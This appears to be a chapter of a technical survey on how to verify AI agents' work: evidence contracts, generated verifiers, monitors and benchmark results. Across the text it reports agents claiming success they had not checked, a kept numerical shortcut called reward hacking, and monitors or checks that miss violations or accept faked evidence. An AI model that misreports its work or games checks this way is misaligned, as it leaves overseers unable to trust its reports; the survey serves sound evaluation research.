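Six rows are easy to fill in by hand, but Dücker and colleagues had 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, which would make 12,320 cells with five verifiers. They developed a three-stage method for grouping criteria by what a verifier has to be able to do, which they call a capability.

In the first stage, a language model reads the task and one criterion, then writes one to three short labels for the skills a verifier would need. It must justify the labels in a sentence that quotes the criterion. In the second stage, software turns each distinct label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar labels into 80 small clusters. The model names and defines each cluster, then merges the 80 into a final list of eight to ten capabilities, none of which may account for more than 40% of the criteria. In the third stage, the model assigns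 each criterion one to three capabilities from the final list, most relevant first.

The result was nine capabilities. The counts below use the most relevant capability for each criterion.

| Capability | What the verifier has to do | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Recompute a figure from its inputs | 522 |
| Visual presentation | Compare fonts, colours, layout and branding with the specification | 406 |
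| Literal data points | Compare a constant in the work with the brief or the source data | 399 |
| Structure | Confirm that the prescribed sections, files and columns exist | 322 |
| Links between components | Trace a value between two places in the work | 227 |
| Labels | Match tab names, axis titles and headers to the specification | 223 |
| Governance and narrative | Confirm that disclosures are present and claims fit the analysis | 129 |
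| Time and sequence | Check that dates, periods and stages are in order | 123 |
| Accounting logic | Check signs, identities and completeness against conventions | 113 |

Dücker and colleagues derived the nine categories from an earlier version of the rubrics and reran only the third stage on the released version. They expect the categories to apply in other fields, though with different contents. In a hospital, for example, "accounting logic" might become a check of doses and contraindications.

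The list shortens the work, but it doesn't fill in any cells. The instructions for the first stage forbid labels that name a tool, a file format or a data source. They also require each capability to make sense for four different verifiers: one that opens the delivered file, one that reads the script the agent used to make it, one that fetches source data with a remote tool, and one that looks at a rendered preview. The categories therefore can't show which of those verifiers has enough evidence, so people have to decide that themselves.

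Two criteria with the same capability can need different columns, so choosing a column once per capability doesn't always work. Some banking criteria about a literal data point state the expected value, such as a figure within 5% of $102.1 billion, so a verifier needs only the delivered file to check them. Another might say only that the figure must match the source, and then the verifier needs the source as well. R2 in the refund example would fit best under "time and sequence", and its evidence is in the trace. The same capability covers the periods in a financial model, but those are in the spreadsheet.

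From the list, Dücker and colleagues identified six capabilities that need access to the original files or the environment, and two that need professional knowledge the criterion doesn't state, such as accounting sign conventions. An observability matrix has no place to record this knowledge. A verifier with access to every file may still be unable to determine which sign a cash outflow should have, so the designer must supply the convention along with the evidence.

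CUA-SEE, a system described in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), automates more of the step from requirement to evidence. It generates test tasks for agents that operate desktop programs, along with the code that checks the results. It splits each task into separate requirements and links each one to a field in the program's state or to a file. It also plans a check for each requirement and labels the requirement covered, partially observable or unverifiable.

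This works because the system has a record of the fields it can read. An adapter for each program extracts its internal state through interfaces such as debugging protocols, and a check may use only fields that appear in the program's catalogue or in a captured snapshot. The rules forbid substitutes such as checking only that a file exists or has the right name. If the system can't find a suitable field, it must declare a gap.

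The middle label is useful because a simple mark can't show partial coverage. The database probe has no mark for R3, so the table omits the fact that the probe can return "unmet" when the database contains no refund. Adding a mark would overstate what the probe can verify.

Wang and colleagues also test the cells after filling them in. One agent, which can't see the checking code, builds a correctly finished state, and the checks must distinguish it from the state before the task began. Each check must also reject examples made to fail it. This mechanical search for look-alike pairs can expose a wrong mark but can't prove that a mark is right, because the system tries only some of the possible states. The finished checks agreed with human judgments of the runs 84.0% of the time. The other 16.0% includes every kind of disagreement, so it doesn't show how many cells were wrong.

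### A published table for 456 telecom runs

Huang published a table of this kind and applied it to real runs. Its rows are checking methods rather than requirements. Instead of marks, its cells describe what each method reads, what it checks and what it cannot observe.

The data are 456 customer-service runs published with the benchmark tau2-bench, four attempts at each of 114 telecom tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so its failure rates are of little use for judging current agents, but its age does not affect what can be learned from a run with each method.

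Huang used twenty rules from the company policy and the troubleshooting guide as requirements. Each states what the agent must do in a certain situation. For example, the agent must identify the customer before changing an account and may add at most 2 GB of data at a time. Human auditors checked the rules and repaired two.

Huang then added the methods one at a time and counted how many runs at least one of them had flagged.

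| Method | Reads | Cannot see | Runs flagged | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Final state and required actions | How the agent got there | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | Complete log | Unlisted rules, the agent's premises, the true state of the world | 338 | 391 |
| Support checker | What the agent had seen before each action | Whether a supported action is correct or allowed | 117 | 401 |
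| Warning monitor | The run so far | Events missing from its training labels | 183 | 407 |

The outcome check is the benchmark's own score. It can miss broken rules, most clearly the rule that forbids the agent to restore a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract is over. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The outcome check still rewarded 22 of those 30. In one of them, the benchmark required only that the agent transfer the customer to a human colleague. The agent did so after restoring the line, and the run got full marks.

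The rule checker reads the whole log and caught all 30 violations, but it missed a different kind of mistake. In another run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. The agent had checked the usage and the price, and the purchase was below the 2 GB limit, so it broke none of the nineteen rules counted (a rule about message format was excluded).

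The support checker flagged that sale because only an exhausted data allowance would have justified it. This checker was a simple stand-in with two tests. A top-up had to follow a reading showing no data left, and a claim to have fixed the fault had to follow a healthy diagnostic result obtained after the agent's last change. Of the 117 runs it flagged, 112 contained an unsupported claim of success. Such a claim can still turn out to be true, so not all of these flags mean the service failed.

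The warning monitor was a small statistical model that predicted from the run so far whether the run would fail. Huang trained it on the outcome check's verdicts, and it detected 161 of the 231 failed runs. It caught none of the 30 violations of the ended-contract rule. Eight of those runs had also failed the outcome check, so the monitor missed them even though it was trained to predict such failures.

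The monitor missed these violations because training on outcomes had not taught it to look for the signs of them in its input. When Huang trained the same kind of monitor on violations of the ended-contract rule, it detected 22 of the 30, although 42 of its 64 alarms were on runs without a violation. In a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the outcome-trained monitor again caught none of the 22 violations of the rule. A monitor trained on the ended-contract rule caught 20, and one trained on rule violations in general caught all 22. Huang's "cannot see" column therefore covers two different limits. The outcome check lacks evidence of how the agent reached the result, whereas the monitor has relevant evidence but was trained on the wrong target. A designer who copied both entries into an observability matrix as blanks would look for more data for the monitor, when it should instead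 be retrained with different labels.

The rise from 231 to 407 flagged runs also needs careful reading, because a flagged run is not necessarily faulty. Only the monitor flagged the last six runs, and all six had passed the outcome check, so they are false alarms by the standard the monitor learned. The total also depends on which rules are on the list. Huang left out a rule against putting text and a tool call in the same message, which the agent broke in 452 of the 456 runs.

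The order of the methods affects how much each appears to add. The support checker raised the total by ten when it came third, but the monitor also flagged five of those. It is fairer to compare the runs that only one method flagged: 95 for the rule checker, seven for the outcome check, six for the monitor and five for the support checker. Without the rule checker, the other three would have flagged 312 runs. The monitor and the outcome check flagged 161 of the same runs, when about 93 would be expected if their flags were independent. That agreement is not independent confirmation, because one learned from the other.

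Part of the rule checker's lead comes from evidence that a company would not normally have. Four of the twenty rules depend on the benchmark's record of the fault planted in the customer's phone, and the agent never saw that record. Those four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations counted, or 57%. A company that ran the same checker on real calls would have to leave those four cells blank unless it could identify the fault from its own logs.

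## How can a check state the evidence it needs before it runs?

An observability matrix shows which verifiers could settle a requirement, but not what the chosen verifier must look at. A verifier that can query the database may still rely on the agent's claim that a refund went through. An observation contract prevents this by specifying, before the check runs, the condition to check, the evidence that may settle it, the time of observation, and the verdict if the evidence is missing.

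*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, for an item that an agent receives from a tool and must use unaltered before it expires, such as a temporary web link.

### What goes into a contract

A check must name the source of every value it compares. In *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote verifier programs that were later run on changed starting data. One task was to assign an issue-tracker record, Plot B3, to a new person without changing its status. The status was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in a changed version. One program had stored the word "Active", so it rejected results that correctly left the record dormant and accepted one that wrongly made it active. Another program compared the status before and after the task and judged every case correctly. The mistake was uncommon, as 163 of the 172 programs that were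 fully correct on the original data were also fully correct on the changed data.

A check also needs to specify its evidence precisely. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) work with agents that configure different parts of a computer network. For each piece of evidence, their contracts specify the device to query, the exact query, a rule for reading the result, and a maximum age. They prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record, or predated a change in the network. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while a program that enforced the contract rejected them all. In another test, they planted visible defects, such as an outdated snapshot, in 24 sets of evidence. The program had no rule for these defects, and two language models,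 GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 sets. It is therefore safer to write rules about source and age into the contract, where software can enforce them, than to rely on a model to notice problems.

A contract can also rule out misleading evidence. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied agents that copied and deleted files in a multi-site storage service where changes take time to spread. In 56 copying runs, agents reported success 21 times when the file had not arrived by the deadline. In 20 of those 21 runs, the agent had looked before reporting. Five times it took the service's acceptance of the transfer job as proof of arrival, and four times it read the whole folder's size instead of the file's.

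Timing also caused errors. The contracts in this study fix the condition, the start and a 30-second deadline before the agent receives the task. A verifier outside the agent's session then reads the stored data every three seconds. These reads showed that 16 of 56 deletion runs missed the deadline. A single read when the agent reported would have accepted nine of those 16. In the copying task, a single read would have accepted only one of 23 late or failed copies, so the value of repeated reads depends on the operation.

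The last part of the contract covers missing evidence. A lookup can return a value, find nothing, fail, or return something out of date. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes these four results because a database timeout does not show that a record is absent. Even a successful lookup that finds nothing shows absence only if the source would have held the record had it existed, and the contract must establish in advance whether it would. *ADF-EA* (2026) adds a verdict of "unknown" for conflicting observations.

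In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) tested an agent on producing a document whose correct content depended on a reply from the requester, and withheld the reply. A check of the final document alone failed all six runs that finished. The full contract found one violation and left the other five runs unresolved, because without the reply nothing determined what the document should contain.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose contracts of this kind for software that agents write. A person approves each contract before any code exists, so the agent that builds the software cannot shape the claims to fit the result. Their experiment did not test the contracts, because the verifiers received the specification directly.

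### Contracts for two refund requirements

Here are possible contracts for R1 and R2 of the refund example.

| | R1: refund is in the database | R2: customer confirmed first |
|---|---|---|
| Applies when | Always | The trace contains a refund call for order 81 |
| Condition | The database holds exactly one new refund on order 81, for $120 | A customer message agreeing to the refund comes before the first refund call |
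| Admissible evidence | Two read-only queries that the pipeline runs on the refund table | The trace, as the pipeline's own software recorded it |
| Inadmissible evidence | The agent's messages and the refund tool's reply | The agent's summary and any field the agent can write |
| Time of observation | Just before the run, and two minutes after it ends | After the run, counting only events before the first refund call |
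| Unmet if | Both queries succeed and show no new refund, several, or a different amount | The trace is complete up to that call and contains no such message |
| Not settled if | Either query fails | Part of the trace before that call is missing |

Writing out R1 shows that its short form didn't specify whether two refunds of $120 would satisfy it. The contract also has to include a query made before the run, because otherwise a refund from last month would look like the agent's work.

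The two-minute wait gives the shop's queue time to finish. Orzechowski and colleagues count a condition as fulfilled if any reading before the deadline satisfies it. That rule would be too lenient for R1 because another program might cancel the refund a minute after it appears. The contract therefore uses the last reading.

The first row follows Huang, whose definition of an obligation includes a condition for when a run tests it. Without that row, an agent that never attempted a refund would pass R2, and a company counting passes would think its agents were good at asking for confirmation.

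The trace is inadmissible as evidence for R1 but is the only admissible evidence for R2, so no general ranking of the two sources would be right for both.

### Veritas fixes the evidence for each task

People can write two contracts by hand, but not thousands, so Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness in which a model writes the verifier. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions. In Veritas, a coding agent reads a task, explores the starting environment and writes a program that will later judge other agents' attempts. The agent sees no reference solution, and no attempts exist yet when it writes the program.

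The agent can easily write a check for evidence that will not be there. It can open anything in the starting environment, whereas its program will run later on whatever the benchmark supplies. The inputs differ between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent has when it writes the verifier | What the verifier has when it judges |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Task and starting database | Trace, database before, database after |
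| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | Task and starting code | The changed code, on which it runs its tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Task and starting environment | Final files |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | Task and starting environment | Final files |
| LLMBar and JudgeBench (choosing between two responses) | Task and both responses | Task and both responses |

On τ²-bench, the verifier can decide whether a requirement like R2 was met because it gets the trace. On the two terminal benchmarks, it could do so only if the order of events had left evidence in the files.

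Veritas puts an "evidence header" at the top of the agent's instructions. It lists the inputs that the verifier will receive and adds three rules:

1. Every check must rest on evidence in the list. If a comparison of the state before and after the run can show whether a requirement is met, that comparison decides, and the verifier uses the trace only for what the state cannot show.
2. The verifier may use nothing outside the list, including solutions the model remembers.
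3. If no listed evidence can show whether a requirement is met, the agent must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a test.

The database overrides the transcript because the transcript is easier to fake.

In one banking task, an agent had to verify a customer's identity before helping with a card application. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted the call that logged the verification, along with its result. The customer still gave a date of birth in the conversation, but the database no longer recorded any verification. Without Veritas's additions, the same coding agent wrote a verifier that accepted the conversation as proof and passed the run. The verifier from Veritas required the database record and failed the run, which matched the benchmark's official verdict.

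That record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the agent's own call, like a "customer confirmed" field that the agent fills in. The database is harder to fake than the conversation only for facts the agent cannot write there itself, such as whether a payment system accepted a refund.

The third rule also has a drawback, since it can let wrong answers pass. One Terminal-Bench task asked for the positions of a hidden feature in six protein sequences. Two verifiers from other harnesses guessed the answer incorrectly and so rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifiers accepted it because they checked only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They would also accept a wrong list of positions that met those conditions. The test did not expose this because every wrong attempt had a missing or damaged answer file. Since a Veritas verifier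 gives one verdict for the whole task, a reader cannot tell from a "pass" that the central requirement went unchecked.

### How often Veritas agrees with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with the benchmarks' official ones. They first tested the official verifiers and kept only the tasks and attempts on which those gave trustworthy verdicts. This was necessary because an agent that did nothing would have passed the official database comparison on 24 of 146 tasks from τ²-bench.

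They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. Suppose the official verifier and the generated one each pass 40% of attempts. By chance they would both pass 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. A verifier that failed every attempt would agree with the official one 60% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one, so a verifier that crashes lowers the score.

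Veritas and seven plain harnesses all ran the same model, GLM-5.2. Veritas is the OpenCode harness with three additions, so the last column below shows what those additions changed.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best plain harness | Plain OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.563 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) | 0.336 |
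| TB-Science 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | 0.474 |

Veritas came first on all four, but most of its leads over the best rival are small. When Zhang and colleagues repeated τ²-bench runs of Claude Code, the two kappas differed by 0.083 in the plain version and 0.040 with the additions, so a lead of 0.061 on that benchmark could be luck. They also developed Veritas on the tasks in the first two rows, but not on the terminal benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, even Veritas, the best harness, produced verifiers that accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions.

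Veritas's lead also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

### How much of the gain comes from the evidence header?

The header is only one of the three additions. Another is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, which the agent searches for duties that the task does not mention. The last is a set of nine writing principles. For example, a verifier must fail an attempt that only claims success, and must not demand an exact match where the task does not. Zhang and colleagues removed one addition at a time and measured kappa again:

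| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 | 0.741 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| Plain OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 |

(The full version scored 0.741 on SWE-bench Verified here and 0.720 in the main comparison because these were separate runs. The library plays no part on that benchmark, where the verifier gets no trace.)

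On τ²-bench, removing the header lowered the score by 0.061, again within the variation between repeated runs. On SWE-bench Verified it lowered the score by 0.162, but mostly because more verifiers failed to return a verdict (46 of 435 attempts, up from 15). Among attempts that did return one, kappa fell only from 0.807 to 0.779. The header therefore helped the agent deliver a program that ran, but there is little sign that it improved the program's judgment.

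Every harness, including the plain ones, received a description of the inputs its verifier would get, because a program written for the wrong inputs cannot run. Removing the header took away the rules and a second copy of the input list, but left that description in place. This experiment therefore does not show that knowing the evidence in advance is unimportant.

The writing principles made the largest difference on τ²-bench. The header and the library gave the agent more information about what to check, but without the principles, nothing kept it from checking too strictly. It wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts, and kappa fell well below that of plain OpenCode.

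An earlier version of Veritas came closer to an observation contract for each requirement. The agent had to declare which evidence each check would read and which requirements no evidence could settle. These declarations were informative, and agents often recognised, for example, that the database could not show a promise made in conversation. But enforcing them did not improve agreement enough to pass the statistical test that Zhang and colleagues had set for keeping a change, so they dropped the enforcement and put the list of evidence at the top.

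### Agent-as-a-Verifier fixes the evidence for each obligation

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, attach the evidence rule to each condition separately. Their verifier receives the task, the trace, the agent's final answer and a copy of the final state, and breaks the task into obligations. An obligation has three parts:

- **Condition:** a statement that a check can confirm or refute.
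- **Minimum evidence basis:** "record" if the trace is enough, or "world" if the evidence must come from the final state.
- **Severity:** "must" if the task makes acceptance depend on the condition, and "should" otherwise.

In the refund example, R1 would be a "must" with basis "world", and R2 a "must" with basis "record".

Record evidence cannot show whether a world obligation was met. A trace in which the refund tool returned "success" is not enough to pass R1, and a trace in which the connection timed out is not enough to fail it, since the refund may still exist. If a check produces evidence below the minimum basis, the system records the check as failed, meaning that the check did not determine whether the obligation was met.

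World evidence ranks above record evidence, so it formally qualifies for a record obligation too. That ranking does not suit R2, because the final database may hold the confirmation and the refund without showing which came first. In a separate step, a model reviews whether the evidence is sufficient, and it would have to reject the database as proof of R2.

One model call lists the obligations that the final result must meet, based on the task and a description of the starting environment. The call has no tools, and its input excludes the trace, the agent's answer and the finished work. If the input included the agent's account, the agent might narrow the goal, for example from "the program works" to "the provided tests pass".

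Another model call then checks the list for two kinds of flaw. The list is missing something if a situation can satisfy every condition when the task has not been done, and it is too strict if a condition can fail when the task has been done properly. This resembles the designer's search for look-alike situations, but it tests the list of conditions instead of the verifier's view. If an objection still stands after the last round, the result stays unverified.

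For each obligation that survives, one model call proposes a check, a second runs it, and a third reviews the evidence. The outcome is "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" (the captured environment does not allow the check) or "failed" (the check or its review did not finish properly). Ordinary software, not a model, combines these outcomes into a verdict:

| Verdict | When the system gives it |
|---|---|
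| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, and at least one rests on the final state |
| Supported | Every condition holds and at least one rests on the final state, but some evidence is limited |
| Partial | At least one check is unavailable, and every other condition holds |
| Unverified | A check failed, or every condition holds but all the evidence comes from the trace |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a "must" condition is false |

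A broken "should" condition counts as unavailable here, so it can lower the verdict to "partial" but cannot refute the work.

Suppose the refund contract contains R1, R2 and R6, all marked "must". If the database shows the refund and the trace shows the earlier confirmation, R1 and R2 hold. R6 is unavailable, so the verdict is "partial". If the database query crashes, the verdict becomes "unverified". If the query succeeds and there is no refund, the work is "refuted", regardless of the results for R2 and R6.

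Under the rule against relying on the trace alone, a task with only requirements like R2 could never get beyond "unverified", even with a complete and reliable trace. The rule suits customer service less well than terminal work, where the result is nearly always a file or a running program.

### Results for Agent-as-a-Verifier

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of several attempts. They took a public set of 445 traces, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and replayed the recorded commands to rebuild each attempt's final state. The choice matters only for the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts.

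The paper compares Agent-as-a-Verifier with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which reads the traces and scores each attempt. With gpt-5.6-luna behind both systems, Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of the 36 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so in 24. The best published setup of LLM-as-a-Verifier, which uses a different model, reached about 28. LLM-as-a-Verifier did worse partly because it hardly separated the attempts, with 139 of its 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

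The result favours checking the final state, but Agent-as-a-Verifier differed in several ways at once. It had more evidence, could run programs on it and did far more work per attempt. Sun and colleagues left testing the evidence rules separately to future work. They also gave credit for a task if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded, which helps a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts more than one that gives fine-grained scores. Six tasks still went wrong, some because of misread requirements rather than missing evidence.

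In a second experiment, the verifier worked alongside an agent. The agent submitted claims as it went and received counterexamples when they failed. On the first two benchmarks below, the system also sent it back to work, up to three times per final claim, if it tried to stop without a finished verification. Both versions of the agent used gpt-5.6-luna:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
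|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding inputs that crash vulnerable programs) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The benchmarks' own tests determined these scores, so the verifier could not inflate them by approving bad work. The agent working alone still solved six Terminal-Bench tasks and three CyberGym tasks that the agent with the verifier did not. Each version attempted each task once, so some of these differences are due to chance. The version with the verifier also took about ten times as long, and the agent working alone might have solved more tasks with that much extra time.

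The verifier also caught an error that a benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix *A* and a matching eigenvector. (An eigenvector *v* is a nonzero vector for which *Av* = λ*v*, where λ is the eigenvalue.) The program's results had to satisfy this equation within a small numerical tolerance. One agent wrote a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that computed the eigenvector's second entry by subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

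After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with two entries of about −5.4 × 10²³ and two smaller than 1. At that size, the computer rounded the two numbers to the same value, so the subtraction gave zero. The second entry of *Av* was then 0.53, while that of λ*v* was 0. The program had received full marks on the benchmark's correctness tests, which used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, partly because the agent had seen a similar failure in its own tests and kept the shortcut. It could also be an ordinary bug that appears only with extreme inputs. In either case, anyone could reproduce the failure by running the program on the matrix the verifier found.

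### One list for the task or one rule for each obligation

Veritas gives the verifier's author a single list of evidence for the whole task. This is easy to set up because each benchmark supplies the same kinds of input for all its tasks. But the author must still decide which evidence suits each requirement, and the final pass or fail does not show what they chose. Agent-as-a-Verifier makes the choice of evidence part of each obligation, and a check that could not run affects the verdict. This makes it closer to the contracts for R1 and R2, although it has only two kinds of evidence. Neither system specifies when each requirement should be observed.

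Both systems rely on a model to list the requirements, and an evidence rule covers only the requirements on that list. R2 comes from company policy, not from the customer's request. The coding agent in Veritas might find such a requirement in its rule library. The model call that compiles the final obligations in Agent-as-a-Verifier has no library to search, so it would have to find the policy in the task description or infer the requirement from general knowledge.

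A model can also choose the right evidence but check it against the wrong condition. In an airline task on τ²-bench, a customer wanted to use her whole free baggage allowance. Claude Code wrote two verifiers for the task, one with Veritas's additions and one without. Both correctly read the number of bags from the new booking in the database. The verifier without the additions required zero bags because no existing booking in the cheapest fare class included any, so it rejected a correct booking. The other applied a rule from the library that tied the allowance to membership level, which entitled this customer to one bag.

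Sun and colleagues saw how much the list can vary when they gave the same failed attempt to two models. The agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and deliver the fifth, but it delivered the wrong one. The first model, gpt-5.6-luna, included the requirement that the document really be fifth, but accepted the agent's own recorded ranking as proof and returned "verified". The second, gpt-5.6-terra, required only that the trace report a fifth-placed document and that the file contain the expected text. Its list did not require the ranking to be correct, and it returned "partial" only because one item was missing from the trace. Sun and colleagues still count this as the better result.

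## How does a pipeline send each check to an agent that holds the evidence?

A contract can name the right evidence for a requirement and still fail if the check goes to a verifier that cannot access that evidence. The pipeline therefore has to choose the verifier, or choose what a versatile verifier should open. In VeriMAP, a planner makes this choice when it divides up the task. In Gandalf, the verifier makes it while inspecting the finished work. Sauron first groups requirements that probably need the same evidence, and ADF-EA relies on contracts that people write for each device.

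### VeriMAP: the planner writes the check with the subtask

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe VeriMAP, which settles how to check each piece of work before any agent does it:

1. A planner, which is a strong model, splits the task into subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds one or more verification functions.
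2. An executor, which is a cheaper model with tools, does one subtask. It sees the instruction and the earlier outputs it needs, but not the overall task, and returns its result as named fields.
3. A verifier applies every verification function to those fields. If the function is Python code, an interpreter runs it. If it is in plain language, a model judges the result against it. The subtask fails if any function fails.
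4. A coordinator returns the error message or explanation to the executor, which by default gets three attempts. If all three fail, the planner reads the record of what happened and writes a new plan.

The planner therefore routes each check to either an interpreter or a model. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, VeriMAP ran an average of 14 Python functions and two plain-language ones per task. On MultiHopRAG, where each question needs facts from several articles, it ran about seven plain-language functions per task and almost no Python ones.

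The planner also decides what information reaches each step. One olympiad problem was to determine whether some real *x* is never a solution of (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever the value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so the executor answered with both numbers. In a rival system, a general-purpose verifier received only the previous step's work and accepted this answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a function that substituted each candidate into the original equation. At *x* = −2 the equation reduces to 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every *a*. The function rejected the answer, and on the next attempt the executor gave only 2.

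The table shows the share of tasks each system got right. The middle system also plans and splits up the work, but its verifier has only the subtask's instruction to judge by.

| Benchmark | One agent with tools | Planning with a general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
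| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The single agent and the planners ran on gpt-4.1 and the executors on gpt-4o-mini, both much weaker than the models of late 2026. VeriMAP beat the general verifier by about 12 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads, but by only 0.6 on MultiHopRAG. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP was 10 points worse than the general verifier on MultiHopRAG, but it beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on Olympiads. Checks written in advance seem to help most when code can test the result.

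They also change which mistakes the verifier makes. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general verifier wrongly passed 71.6% of tasks, which is every task its system got wrong, and wrongly failed none. VeriMAP's functions wrongly passed 23.0% and wrongly failed 21.6%.

VeriMAP has a more basic limit for a task like the refund, because its verifier checks only the fields that the executor returns. If the result is a program or a number, those fields contain the work itself. For the refund agent, they might contain only the agent's report, such as "refund_status: done". A verification function for R1 could test that field correctly without checking the database. To check the database, the planner would have to write a function that queries it, and the pipeline would have to give that function access.

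### Gandalf: the verifier chooses its own probes

Dücker and colleagues argue that nobody can plan a check from the text of a requirement alone. Two requirements of the same kind may need different files, tools and sequences of steps. Their verifier, Gandalf, therefore chooses these as it inspects the work.

Gandalf's judge is an agent with a terminal, a file editor and whatever tools the environment offers for querying data. It receives the task, a batch of requirements, the working agent's final message and, optionally, guidance a person has written once for a whole set of tasks. It opens a file or runs a command, then uses the result to decide what to do next. It finishes when it has a verdict for every requirement, with its reasons and the evidence it checked. If some verdicts are missing, Gandalf runs the judge again on those requirements only.

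Archipelago, by comparison, follows a fixed sequence. It extracts the content of the changed documents before any model determines what evidence each requirement needs, so the extraction may drop a formula needed to check R4.

With a verifier like Gandalf, the designer decides what evidence it can access. That access has varied between tests. For the investment-banking tasks, Dücker and colleagues put the full trace in Gandalf's workspace. They also put a copy there for the personal-productivity tasks, but Gandalf's instructions did not point to it. In the main comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, Gandalf had no trace. Its column in an observability matrix therefore needs to note the configuration.

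### Sauron: requirements that share evidence go to one investigator

Gandalf splits a long list of requirements into batches by number, while Sauron, the verifier by Sanayei and colleagues, groups them by the evidence they are likely to need. A small model reads the user's request and the requirements, then groups those that seem to depend on the same file, tool calls or part of the run. Each group has up to 12 requirements by default. Ordinary software ensures that each requirement appears in exactly one group, and separate investigators handle the groups in parallel.

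In the refund example, R1 and R3 would probably share an investigator because both need the refund record, while R4 would have its own. The grouping model does not receive the trace or the final state, so its groups are guesses. A bad guess wastes effort, but each investigator can still get the evidence because they can all query the same sources. When Sanayei and colleagues gave each requirement its own investigator, F1 fell by only 0.01, which suggests that grouping mainly avoids repeated work.

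Each investigator also receives a short summary of the run with suggested places to look. The investigator may follow the suggestions but may not cite the summary as evidence.

The investigator uses queries to retrieve small pieces of the trace and the final state, which are not included in its prompt. A search returns up to 20 matches by default, and no reply can exceed 24,000 characters. To check R2, an investigator could search for the customer's confirmation and for the refund call, then ask which came first.

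The investigator cannot base a verdict directly on what it has read. It must first submit each finding as a claim with an evidence type and a locator, which is the exact place where the evidence is. Sauron has 12 evidence types, each with its own rule about locators. A claim about the order of events must cite exactly two events, for example, and a claim that the trace and the final state disagree must cite both. The claim then goes through these steps:

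1. Software rejects the claim if the locator does not fit the evidence type.
2. Software fetches the cited material from its source and rejects the claim if the source is missing.
3. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value of 120, software makes the comparison. Otherwise, a separate model call decides whether the material fully supports the claim. That call sees only the claim and the material, not the investigator's reasoning.
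4. When the investigator proposes a verdict, another component called the finalizer accepts it only if verified claims support it.

In larger groups, the finalizer also makes a model call for any requirement about "all" or "every" item, to check that the claims cover the whole set. Sauron saves each verdict with a receipt that lists its reasons, claims and locators, so a person can look up the same evidence.

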